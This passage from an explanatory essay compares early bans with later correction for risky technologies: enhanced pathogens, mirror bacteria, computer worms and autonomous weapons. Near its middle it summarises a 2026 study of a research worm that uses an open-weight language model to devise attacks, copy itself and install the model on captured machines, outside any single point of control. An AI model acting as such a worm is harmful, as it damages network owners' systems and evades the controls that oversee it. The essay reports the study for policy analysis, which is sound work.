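A ban on American funding could also push the work abroad. One of the two H5N1 laboratories was in Rotterdam, and American rules could influence it because the United States funded it. If another funder had taken over, that influence would have ended. A national ban can still be useful without stopping every laboratory. If half the laboratories doing equally risky work stopped and no others replaced them, the risk of an accident would fall by about half. Ebright, who worried that the new rules would target only foreign laboratories, stressed that the research is just as dangerous in the United States.

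### Mirror organisms

A footnote to the first of the seven outcomes adds the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms.

Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and other natural enemies that limit bacteria in the wild. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape much of the control that immune systems and natural enemies provide. It could infect people, animals and plants that had little defence against it, and it might keep multiplying in soil and water. Doctors might find drugs that worked for some patients, but they couldn't use them to treat whole ecosystems.

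In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned of these risks in *Science*. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

The forecast of harm rests on theory. A mirror bacterium might grow poorly, for example, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. The 38 scientists thought it could find enough to live on, but nobody can test this fully without making the organism. According to 虎嗅网's article, some other scientists consider a ban premature. No government has passed a law against the work.

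The case for acting early is nevertheless stronger for mirror bacteria than for most pathogen research. No patient depends on them and no industry sells them, so a ban now would do little harm. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines, without making a living mirror cell. Collingridge's dilemma is also less severe than usual, because regulators already know that mirror bacteria could reproduce and that nobody has a way to remove them from the wild.

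### Control of samples and control of knowledge

People can sometimes recall a pathogen while it is still in laboratories. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received H2N2 influenza by mistake in kits for checking the quality of their tests. The virus had stopped circulating in 1968, so people born later had no immunity to it. On 13 April, American and international health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed. The recall was possible because the samples had known recipients and did not multiply in storage.

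Knowledge spreads only when people pass it on, but publishing it is still irreversible. There is no list of everyone who has received a published result, readers can copy it easily, and destroying one copy doesn't affect the others.

In the H5N1 dispute, knowledge of how to alter the virus spread, but no public evidence suggests that the altered viruses ever left their laboratories. Fouchier had told the conference in Malta what was possible before the advisory board made its recommendation. The board could still try to keep the details secret, but it gave up in 2012. The 1977 influenza virus, by contrast, spread around the world without anyone publishing how to make it. Knowledge is still probably more likely to get out than samples, because researchers usually want to publish what they learn, while laboratories try to contain their samples.

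Even after knowledge of how to make a pathogen has spread, people still need skill, equipment and materials to make it, and a government can restrict some of these. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter asking American lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. The signatories warned that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from acquiring biological weapons.

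Knowledge can also undo earlier physical control of a pathogen. Scientists recreated the extinct 1918 influenza virus after working out its genetic sequence, so a pathogen that has disappeared from nature may not be gone for good. This is a good reason for the policy to ban recreating extinct agents, but a ban cannot erase the knowledge of how to do it.

The policy does little to control publication. It calls for researchers to plan how they will handle sensitive information and suggests that journals consider stricter reviews. The Biological Weapons Convention does not regulate what scientists may publish either. This makes the exemption for computational work a serious gap, because a harmful design can circulate before anyone seeks funding to build it. A funding agency can at least refuse to fund a laboratory experiment before there is a result to publish. In 2011, the advisory board began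 its review after the H5N1 experiments were finished and the papers were written.

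## Why were computer worms left to later correction?

Enhancing a pathogen takes a laboratory, materials and usually a grant, any of which a government can withhold, but writing a worm takes only a computer and some programming skill. Most governments have therefore punished people for releasing worms and left computer owners, software companies and volunteers to clean up afterwards. This approach grew out of an accident in 1988.

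### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories. Morris wanted to show how poor the network's security was. He meant the worm to spread unnoticed and leave each machine usable, but he underestimated how often copies would reinfect the same machine, and computers around the country slowed down or crashed.

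Morris tried to correct the mistake himself. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court ruling in his case, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The worm had already clogged the network, so the message arrived too late to help.

The audit office of the US Congress reported that the worm had reached up to 6,000 computers within hours (GAO, 1989). That figure was extrapolated from the share of machines infected at one university, and a Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely. Computer experts, mostly at universities, cleared the worm from most sites within two days.

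The correction was not well organised. People who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the internet, which protected them but also cut them off from instructions for removing it. The University of California, Berkeley, posted a repair for the flaws within two days, yet almost a month later some sites had still not reconnected. One large manufacturer told GAO that a single repair could require about 12 different patches and cost millions of dollars to distribute. Publishing a patch also revealed the flaw to intruders, who could then attack sites that had not yet installed the patch.

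In mid-November the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, with a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. CERT could recommend action but, GAO noted, had "no authority" to order any. Other governments and large companies created similar teams, and in 1990 they formed an international association to share warnings.

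No federal law was aimed at worms, so prosecutors used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A jury convicted Morris, and lawyers usually count this as the first felony conviction under the Act. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit held that it only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission. A law that required intent to cause damage might have excused Morris. The ruling suits self-propagating technologies because people who release them may not know how far they will spread.

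The punishment did little for the victims. The Harvard researcher estimated total losses at between $100,000 and $10 million, so the fine was between a tenth and a thousandth of those losses.

### Why writing a worm mostly stayed legal

Congress later widened the Act, but Panettiere, writing for the Georgia Tech library, notes that it targets people who knowingly transmit malicious code. Most virus writers use only their own computers while writing. According to Stanford University's account of virus law, writing a virus is not an offence in itself in many countries, while in others even researchers who exchange samples might be breaking the law.

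Governments hesitated to ban the code partly because a ban could put researchers at risk. To recognise worms, antivirus companies have to collect them, run them and send them to one another. Security testers break into their clients' networks with permission, using much the same programs as criminals. Whether such a program is used for defence or attack depends mostly on who runs it and on whose machines, and nobody can tell that from the code.

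A ban would also have been hard to enforce. Defense officials told GAO that creating a virus for a personal computer took only moderate programming skill. Police would have had to search private computers to find people writing worms. A ban obeyed mainly by law-abiding people would have taken samples away from defenders but not from criminals.

In the United States, there is also a constitutional objection to banning virus publication. The First Amendment protects most writing about crime unless it incites imminent lawless action. Panettiere sets out the argument that publishing a virus is not incitement of this kind, because the author does not know who will read it or whether they will act on it.

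Japan made it a crime in 2011 to create a virus without a legitimate reason. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime asks its members to punish people who make hacking tools for criminal use, with an exception for authorised testing. Laws like these depend on the author's purpose, and police often have no evidence of that until after an attack.

Relying on prosecution also had a weakness, since a worm can spread to countries whose laws cannot reach its author. In 2000, investigators in the Philippines identified a suspect in the release of ILOVEYOU, a program that spread around the world by email. Prosecutors dropped the case because the country had no law against what he was accused of. The Philippines passed one that June, but it came too late to apply to him.

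### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The most ambitious international attempt to impose controls in advance targeted exports. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added controls related to "intrusion software". The members were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The new controls covered products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

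Security researchers objected that this covered much of their own work. A researcher might have needed an export licence to send a colleague abroad a program demonstrating a flaw, and a company might have needed one to share samples with its foreign offices during an outbreak. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls. The security industry opposed them so strongly that the department shelved the draft and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

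In December 2017 the members narrowed the controls. They exempted technical information exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks, excluded ordinary software updates, and limited the part about operating intrusion software to products that command and control it. The remaining restrictions suited their original purpose better, because a company that sells spyware has customers, contracts and a reputation with the licensing office. They could have almost no effect on a worm that somebody wrote at home and released without selling it.

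### What stopped each outbreak

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread too fast for anyone to stop. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable ones within 10 minutes. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same team's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The worm slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic was filling the networks.

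Microsoft had released a patch six months before Slammer appeared. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to distinguish from legitimate traffic. The blocking relieved the networks, but Moore and colleagues found that it had no effect on the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Owners could remove the worm by restarting the machine, and the patch kept it from coming back. Slammer destroyed no files, but it overloaded networks, which disabled cash machines and caused flight cancellations. Nobody has publicly identified its author.

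Conficker lasted much longer. It appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and infected millions of computers. Infected machines looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed daily. Early in 2009 Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a coalition to register or block those addresses before the worm's authors could use them. A new version then raised the number of possible addresses to 50,000 a day, so the coalition had to enlist the address registries of more than 100 countries and territories.

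The coalition largely kept the worm's creators from controlling the infected computers, but it could not remove the worm itself. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million computers were still infected six years later, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Many owners had no reason to act because the worm did nothing they would notice.

The WannaCry worm spread in May 2017, encrypting the files on infected computers and demanding a ransom. It reached hundreds of thousands of machines in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address to track the infection and found that the worm shut itself down whenever it received a response from it. Microsoft had issued a patch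 in March and now issued another for old, unsupported versions of Windows. Machines without the patch remained vulnerable, and in August 2018 a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a registry from which programmers download free components for their software. It stole the login credentials of components' maintainers and used them to publish infected versions of their other work. It infected more than 500 components. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, removed the infected versions and blocked uploads containing the worm's code. In November a second version infected hundreds more components and published stolen credentials in tens of thousands of public code repositories. GitHub also tightened its rules on who could publish and how they had to log in.

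| Outbreak | Reach | What limited it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 computers | Disconnection, then repairs within days | Some sites offline for a month |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 computers, most within 10 minutes | A shortage of uninfected machines, then restarts and a patch | Scattered infections |
| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of computers | A coalition that blocked its instructions, and a patch | Nearly a million infections after six years |
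| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of computers within days | An accidental off-switch and patches | Unpatched machines, and variants |
| npm attacks, 2025 | Hundreds of components in each wave | Removal and blocking by the registry | Stolen credentials that owners had to replace |

### A worm released to repair machines

In August 2003, someone tried to correct one worm with another. Blaster was spreading through Windows computers, and within a week a second worm, Welchia, was entering through the same flaw. Welchia removed Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author had also set it to delete itself the following year.

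Welchia nevertheless did considerable damage. It searched for other machines so aggressively that it overwhelmed networks, including the one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks, and the State Department had to suspend computer checks on visa applicants. It also patched and restarted machines before administrators could test the patch or choose a quiet time to restart, as they normally would.

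Any countermeasure that has to overtake a worm by copying itself shares part of this difficulty, because it must search for vulnerable computers at least as fast as the worm and so puts a similar load on the network. Its author also cannot easily withdraw it or fix a mistake, as Morris had discovered. Reversal drives raise the same concern in biology. Good intentions would have been no defence for Welchia's author under the Second Circuit's reading of the law in Morris's case, because the author had deliberately entered other people's computers.

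### What correction relied on

Patches worked because each worm had a fixed set of ways to enter a computer. Once an owner had closed them, no copy of that worm could get in. Blocking a worm's traffic also relied on its copies being alike. Every copy of Slammer, for example, looked much the same.

A patch helps only if somebody installs it. In 1989 GAO found that some sites left flaws open through neglect or lack of skill, and that some managers feared the patch would contain errors of its own. Owners still delay installing patches. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in its 2026 annual review that even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a patch (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

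Worms were easier to contain when they depended on central services. Conficker needed web addresses and the npm worm needed the registry, so a few organisations could obstruct every copy. Slammer needed neither, and although large internet providers could in principle have blocked its traffic, as in the containment simulations, they would have had to do so automatically within minutes.

Owners could also erase an infected machine and restore its files from a backup, which made it much less harmful to respond late. Nothing equivalent exists for a wild population altered by a gene drive. In June 2017 the NotPetya worm, which did more than $10 billion of damage, destroyed most of the shipping company Maersk's computer network. Maersk rebuilt it with the help of one intact copy of essential data, on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. But backups cannot make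 stolen data secret again or compensate a patient for a cancelled operation.

Luck also played a part. Experts told GAO that with a few changes Morris's worm could have erased files, and Slammer's author could have made it destructive. Governments that saw mostly repairable damage had little reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban on writing such code.

Deterrence probably contributed less than any of these. Morris was caught, but the people who wrote Slammer and Welchia were not, and the North Korean programmer whom the United States charged over WannaCry in 2018 has never stood trial.

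### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) showed that a worm no longer needs a fixed set of attacks. The researchers built a worm that uses an open-weight model to examine each machine and devise an attack for it. They ran it 15 times, for a week each time and without human help, on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had given common security weaknesses.

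On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (61.8% of the network). The paper also says the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm had identified. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The model was small enough to run on one graphics processor, and the worm installed it on captured machines that had one. Copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines.

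This removes the main support for later correction, because when a patch closes one route, the worm can look for another. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. Guan and colleagues say it can use such a warning within hours. Owners would then have very little time to install a patch before intruders used the flaw, a race that GAO described in 1989.

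Central control also becomes weaker. A company that offers its AI model as an online service can refuse requests or close an account, but this worm runs its own copies of the model. Guan and colleagues conclude that removing any single point would not stop it.

Owners can still disconnect infected machines, erase them and restore their files. Copies of the worm on weaker devices also depend on captured machines with graphics processors to run the model, so an organisation that protected those few machines especially well could cut many copies off from it.

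The worm was also slow. Guan and colleagues report that it took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Infections therefore doubled roughly every 30 hours, more than 10,000 times slower than Slammer's initial rate. Defenders who noticed such a worm after three days might find about five infected machines, few enough to deal with by hand. The researchers expect this delay to shrink as models and hardware become more efficient.

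The worm would probably not spread as well on a real network. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, and they describe their network as a "worst-case" design without internal barriers, adding that even basic barriers would greatly limit the spread. Suppose each copy can take over a tenth of the machines it can reach. If it can reach all 32 others, R is 3.2. If the owner divides the network so that each machine can reach only five others, R is 0.5 and the worm dies out.

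The test understated the danger in other respects, because the team deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, used a small model and left out improvements that a criminal might want. The 61.8% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular company, but the experiment showed that a freely available model can sustain a worm that no single patch would stop.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

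The attacks that defenders have reported since then are less novel. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by Britain's NCSC on 24 November, describes a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. People still choose the targets, so this is mainly proliferation of hacking tools rather than self-propagation. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

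The assessment supports continued reliance on correction, but owners have less time to make corrections. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) cites an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike who described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which an AI agent found and used a way in within 90 minutes. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each attack, which makes the software harder to recognise from earlier cases.

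A week later the NCSC issued a more urgent warning, after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test even though it contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. The agency's November assessment had described the attacks criminals were carrying out, while the new warning concerned what the best models could do. The earlier advice could therefore be right about current attacks and still become outdated quickly.

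Patching within hours is also risky, because owners have less time to test what they install. Johnson reports that American policymakers are already worried about outages that seem to have been caused partly by the rush to patch flaws found by AI.

The NCSC still expects defenders to keep an advantage because they own their networks and can change them, but only if they invest in defending them. Martin reports that Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents intended to detect and block attacks at machine speed. The British government also plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products, which would give them a stronger reason to remove flaws before a worm or its author finds them.

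## Why have autonomous weapons not been banned before their use?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 without agreeing to ban any of them, and a few have since appeared in combat. An early ban ought to be easier for these weapons than for computer worms, because they spread only when people decide to buy or build them, and governments control their armies much more closely than they control programmers.

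### How the weapons spread

Armies adopt autonomous weapons partly because they expect their rivals to. Suppose two hostile states each decide whether to field them. If neither does, both stay at 0. If only one does, it gains 5 and the other loses 10. If both do, each loses 3, because it has paid for the weapons without gaining an advantage. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by fielding them, since gaining 5 is better than staying at 0 and losing 3 is better than losing 10. Both therefore end up at −3, though both would prefer 0. A treaty could keep them at 0, but each would want to know whether the other was cheating.

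Autonomous weapons are cheap to copy because they can use commercial parts. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) describes a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a military AI arms race and pointed out that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly materials. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. Its computer used a module that the American company Nvidia sells commercially. Software is even cheaper to copy, because once engineers have trained a program to recognise vehicles, they can install it on another 10,000 drones for almost nothing.

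Jamming gives armies a further reason to want autonomy. Most attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have depended on a radio link to a pilot, and both sides jam these links heavily. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that software able to steer a drone without a link raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A pilot still picks the target for most of these drones and the software steers only the last stretch, so they are not fully autonomous weapons. But an army that has them already owns much of the equipment needed for drones that choose their own targets.

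Both sides also avoid jamming by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers cannot block the cable's signal, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), supporters of autonomous weapons value their speed most, because there is no delay between a human's command and the weapon's response. An army that waits for human approval may lose an exchange of fire with a rival whose weapons react in a fraction of a second.

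### What armies could undo

An autonomous weapon cannot reproduce, so an army can get rid of it by scrapping it, unlike the Oregon bentgrass, which grew back. If the autonomy comes from software, the army could keep the drone and delete the program that chooses targets.

Getting rid of the know-how would be much harder. Engineers would remember how they built the weapons, and copies of the trained software and the battlefield footage used to train it would survive in places inspectors didn't know about. Even a state that had destroyed all its weapons could rebuild them within months. Large stockpiles also make disarmament risky, because a rival that secretly kept a tenth of its drones would have a great advantage over a state that kept none.

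Armies may also come to depend on the weapons. An army that flies 10,000 drones with one pilot each needs 10,000 pilots. If software let one supervisor manage 20 drones, the army would need only 500 people. A later ban would force it to train 9,500 more pilots, perhaps during a war, or to ground 95% of its drones. Its generals would probably oppose the ban, as Collingridge's account of entrenched technologies would predict.

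### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council, and campaigners founded the coalition Stop Killer Robots. The talks soon moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016 and set up a group of government experts, which first met in 2017.

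For years the UN expert group on autonomous weapons was only asked to discuss and report. In 2023 the members asked it to draft "elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair then revised a draft from one session to the next. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed. That month nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

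The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, moved faster. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour, and 166 states supported another a year later. Russia voted against both, and the United States joined the opponents in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions express a wish for rules but are not binding.

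In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that governments conclude a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. He and the International Committee of the Red Cross repeated the appeal in August 2026 (*UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, The Irish Times, 2026). He leaves office at the end of the year without a treaty.

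Campaigners could have abandoned talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons earlier. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each turned to separate talks after one failure there, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for ten years, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted diplomacy.

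### What governments and campaigners want

Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross has recommended the same ban since 2021, as well as a ban on weapons whose effects their users cannot predict. It also wants binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over any use of force. Many governments would accept such rules without a broad ban. They argue that the existing laws of war were not written for automated decisions about whom to attack.

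Russia replies that those laws already govern autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Britain has also argued in the past that existing law is enough. The United States prefers voluntary norms and controls that each government imposes on its own forces. The Pentagon, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that gives commanders more discretion than "meaningful human control".

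### The conference of November 2026

The Convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Beforehand, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes a plan for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Most states backed the somewhat slower aim of a binding protocol by 2028.

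Because the Convention works by consensus, the majority had to bargain with the states that objected. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account, though Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and on Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

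When the experts finish in 2028, Russia or the United States could again use the consensus rule to keep the instrument from binding anyone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The number of states in favour depends on what they are asked to support. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states supported a non-binding General Assembly resolution, more than 70 accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, and 50 signed the call for a strict timetable. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes some of them only as open to negotiating. These states might reject a particular ban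 after reading it.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

Existing law is enough only if courts can deal with unlawful attacks afterwards, and critics say that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap. Suppose a commander sends a weapon that has passed its tests to hunt tanks, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and the commander neither meant to hit a bus nor had reason to expect it. The programmers may have finished their work years earlier in another country. Nobody can punish the weapon itself, which is the complaint in the headline of Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

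Defenders of existing law reply that a person always decides to use the weapon and remains responsible for that decision. The Convention's members endorsed this principle in 2019, agreeing that accountability cannot pass to machines. A commander who knows that a weapon confuses buses with tanks breaks the law by launching it at a town. The state is also responsible for what its forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. People make such mistakes too, often without facing trial, so the accountability gap is not unique to machines.

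The reply is most convincing when the same failure happens repeatedly, because after the third bus no commander can claim to be surprised. It does not help much after a first, unexpected failure. The state still owes compensation in principle, but states at war seldom pay the other side's victims, and usually no court can make them. Evidence may also be missing, because an attack drone generally destroys itself along with its target. If it has no radio link, it cannot send back a record of what its sensors detected, and no one can call off the attack when they see the bus. The lack of a link protects the drone from jamming, but it also makes such failures harder to prevent and punish.

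Existing law does not explicitly require human control of autonomous weapons. Such a requirement would narrow the accountability gap, because courts could then punish a commander for failing to keep control even if nobody intended the resulting deaths.

### Weapons that inspectors cannot recognise

Even governments that wanted a ban would have to consider whether they could check one another's compliance. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe proposed that two features of a technology make this difficult.

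Two features of a technology affect how hard an arms control treaty is to verify. One is how closely its military and civilian versions resemble each other. If they look alike, other states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating. The other is integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who check a widely used technology may learn secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. When the versions look alike and the technology is widely used, states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

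They tested the idea on 24 military technologies, some of which they divided into periods because the technology had changed. These four show the possible combinations:

| Technology | Do civilian versions look different? | Is it widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Yes | No | Limits, with several ways of checking them |
| Nuclear technology, 1945–2020 | No | No | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
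| Ships, 1869–2020 | Yes | Yes | Limits that states checked with their own intelligence |
| Drones, 2006–2020 | No | Yes | Proposals but no agreements |

The prospects for an agreement can improve, as they did with rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known sites. Each side could now tell the other's missiles from its space rockets without on-site inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

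Until about 2006, military drones were easy to recognise and had few civilian uses, and some arms agreements covered them. Cheap commercial drones then came to resemble military ones and spread through many industries. By this account, compliance with a treaty on armed drones would have been much easier to check in 2000 than in 2020.

Autonomy makes checking even harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish an autonomous drone not only from a civilian one but also from a remotely piloted one. The two military drones can look identical, so inspectors would have to examine the software, which the owner could replace the next day. An army would also have good reason to refuse such an inspection, since an enemy that learned how the software recognised tanks could work out how to disguise them.

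States have sometimes avoided this difficulty by banning only the use of a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe cite the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Use was the part that others could most easily observe. Even the use of autonomous weapons may be hard to observe, because witnesses who see a drone strike a lorry cannot tell whether a pilot chose the target.

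The evidence for the theory is suggestive, but it rests on Vaynman and Volpe's own classification of the cases. Only five cases fall into the dead zone, and one of them, biological weapons after 1953, still produced a treaty, though without verification procedures. So states can agree to a ban that they cannot check. The theory also does not fully explain what happened in Geneva. Russia resisted negotiating any prohibitions, even before anyone had settled how inspectors would check them. A simpler explanation is that it wanted to keep useful weapons. Verification problems would matter more if the great powers ever wanted a deal.

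### Why earlier campaigns were a poor model

Campaigners took much of their approach from the movements that had won bans on landmines and blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer compared the three campaigns and concluded that some of the old methods would not work for autonomous weapons.

Those weapons caused recognisable injuries, which gave campaigners a simple message. No wound is typical of an autonomous weapon, because almost any weapon can be made autonomous. Rosert and Sauer therefore regard autonomy as a function that an army can add to a weapon or use only part of the time. They doubt that anyone can define autonomous weapons clearly enough to ban them as a category. The name "killer robots" attracted attention, but it made the subject sound like science fiction and helped opponents to call a ban premature.

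In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer criticise the argument that autonomous weapons should be banned because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. That argument had worked against landmines, which explode under anyone. But software improves, and Rosert and Sauer warn that people who object to autonomous weapons only on this ground would have to accept them once the software was good enough. They prefer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, however accurate the machine is. Sceptics can ask whether killing people by firing an artillery shell at a map reference respects their dignity any more.

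Some have recommended a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over weapons, instead of a ban on a category of them. Governments would not have to list forbidden machines, but they would still have to agree on how much control is meaningful. A soldier who approves 60 targets an hour has a minute for each, and might do little more than press a button.

Rosert and Sauer also advised campaigners to stay in the Convention and press for majority voting, since the treaty does not strictly require consensus. In 2020 only 30 members supported a ban, and no influential government was leading the effort. They cited research suggesting that a new norm begins to spread quickly once about a third of all states, or around 64, support it. If the campaigners' count of 98 is even roughly right, talks outside the Convention look more promising now than they did then, partly because Ireland, France and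 Germany are among the states pressing for negotiations. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people must now negotiate elsewhere. Majority voting or separate talks could produce a treaty without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join it.

### Is it too late?

Some autonomous weapons were already in use before talks on a ban began. Ships have long carried defensive guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Rosert and Sauer also identify the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar and then dives at it, as fully autonomous and already in service. Any ban on these weapons would be a later correction, and few governments want one.

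The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests limited use of newer autonomous weapons. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to them in lorries. The service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. People had already assigned the targets, so the drones did not choose whom to attack. Russia's V2U came closer to doing so, if Ukraine described it correctly, but a country at war has reasons to exaggerate its enemy's weapons and may misread them. In November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, but she included AI that helps people find targets. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News that month reported activists' claim that drones able to strike independently have been used "in some select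 instances", and added that they have not been rolled out widely.

It is therefore too late to prevent the technology from being developed. Governments could still ban weapons that select people as targets before most armies depend on them, and such a ban would not cover ship defences or anti-radar weapons. It could not remove the capability, because a camera and computer that recognise a lorry can also recognise a soldier. But it could keep armies from buying such weapons openly, training with them and reorganising their units around them, which is much of what would make a later ban difficult.

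The two years of talks do not preserve that opportunity, because the Geneva decision imposes no moratorium and armies may go on developing and deploying these weapons while the experts draft. In the earlier example of irreversible release, waiting was valuable because nobody released anything in the meantime. A government that resisted a ban in 2026 to keep its options open might resist one in 2028 because its army already relied on the weapons.

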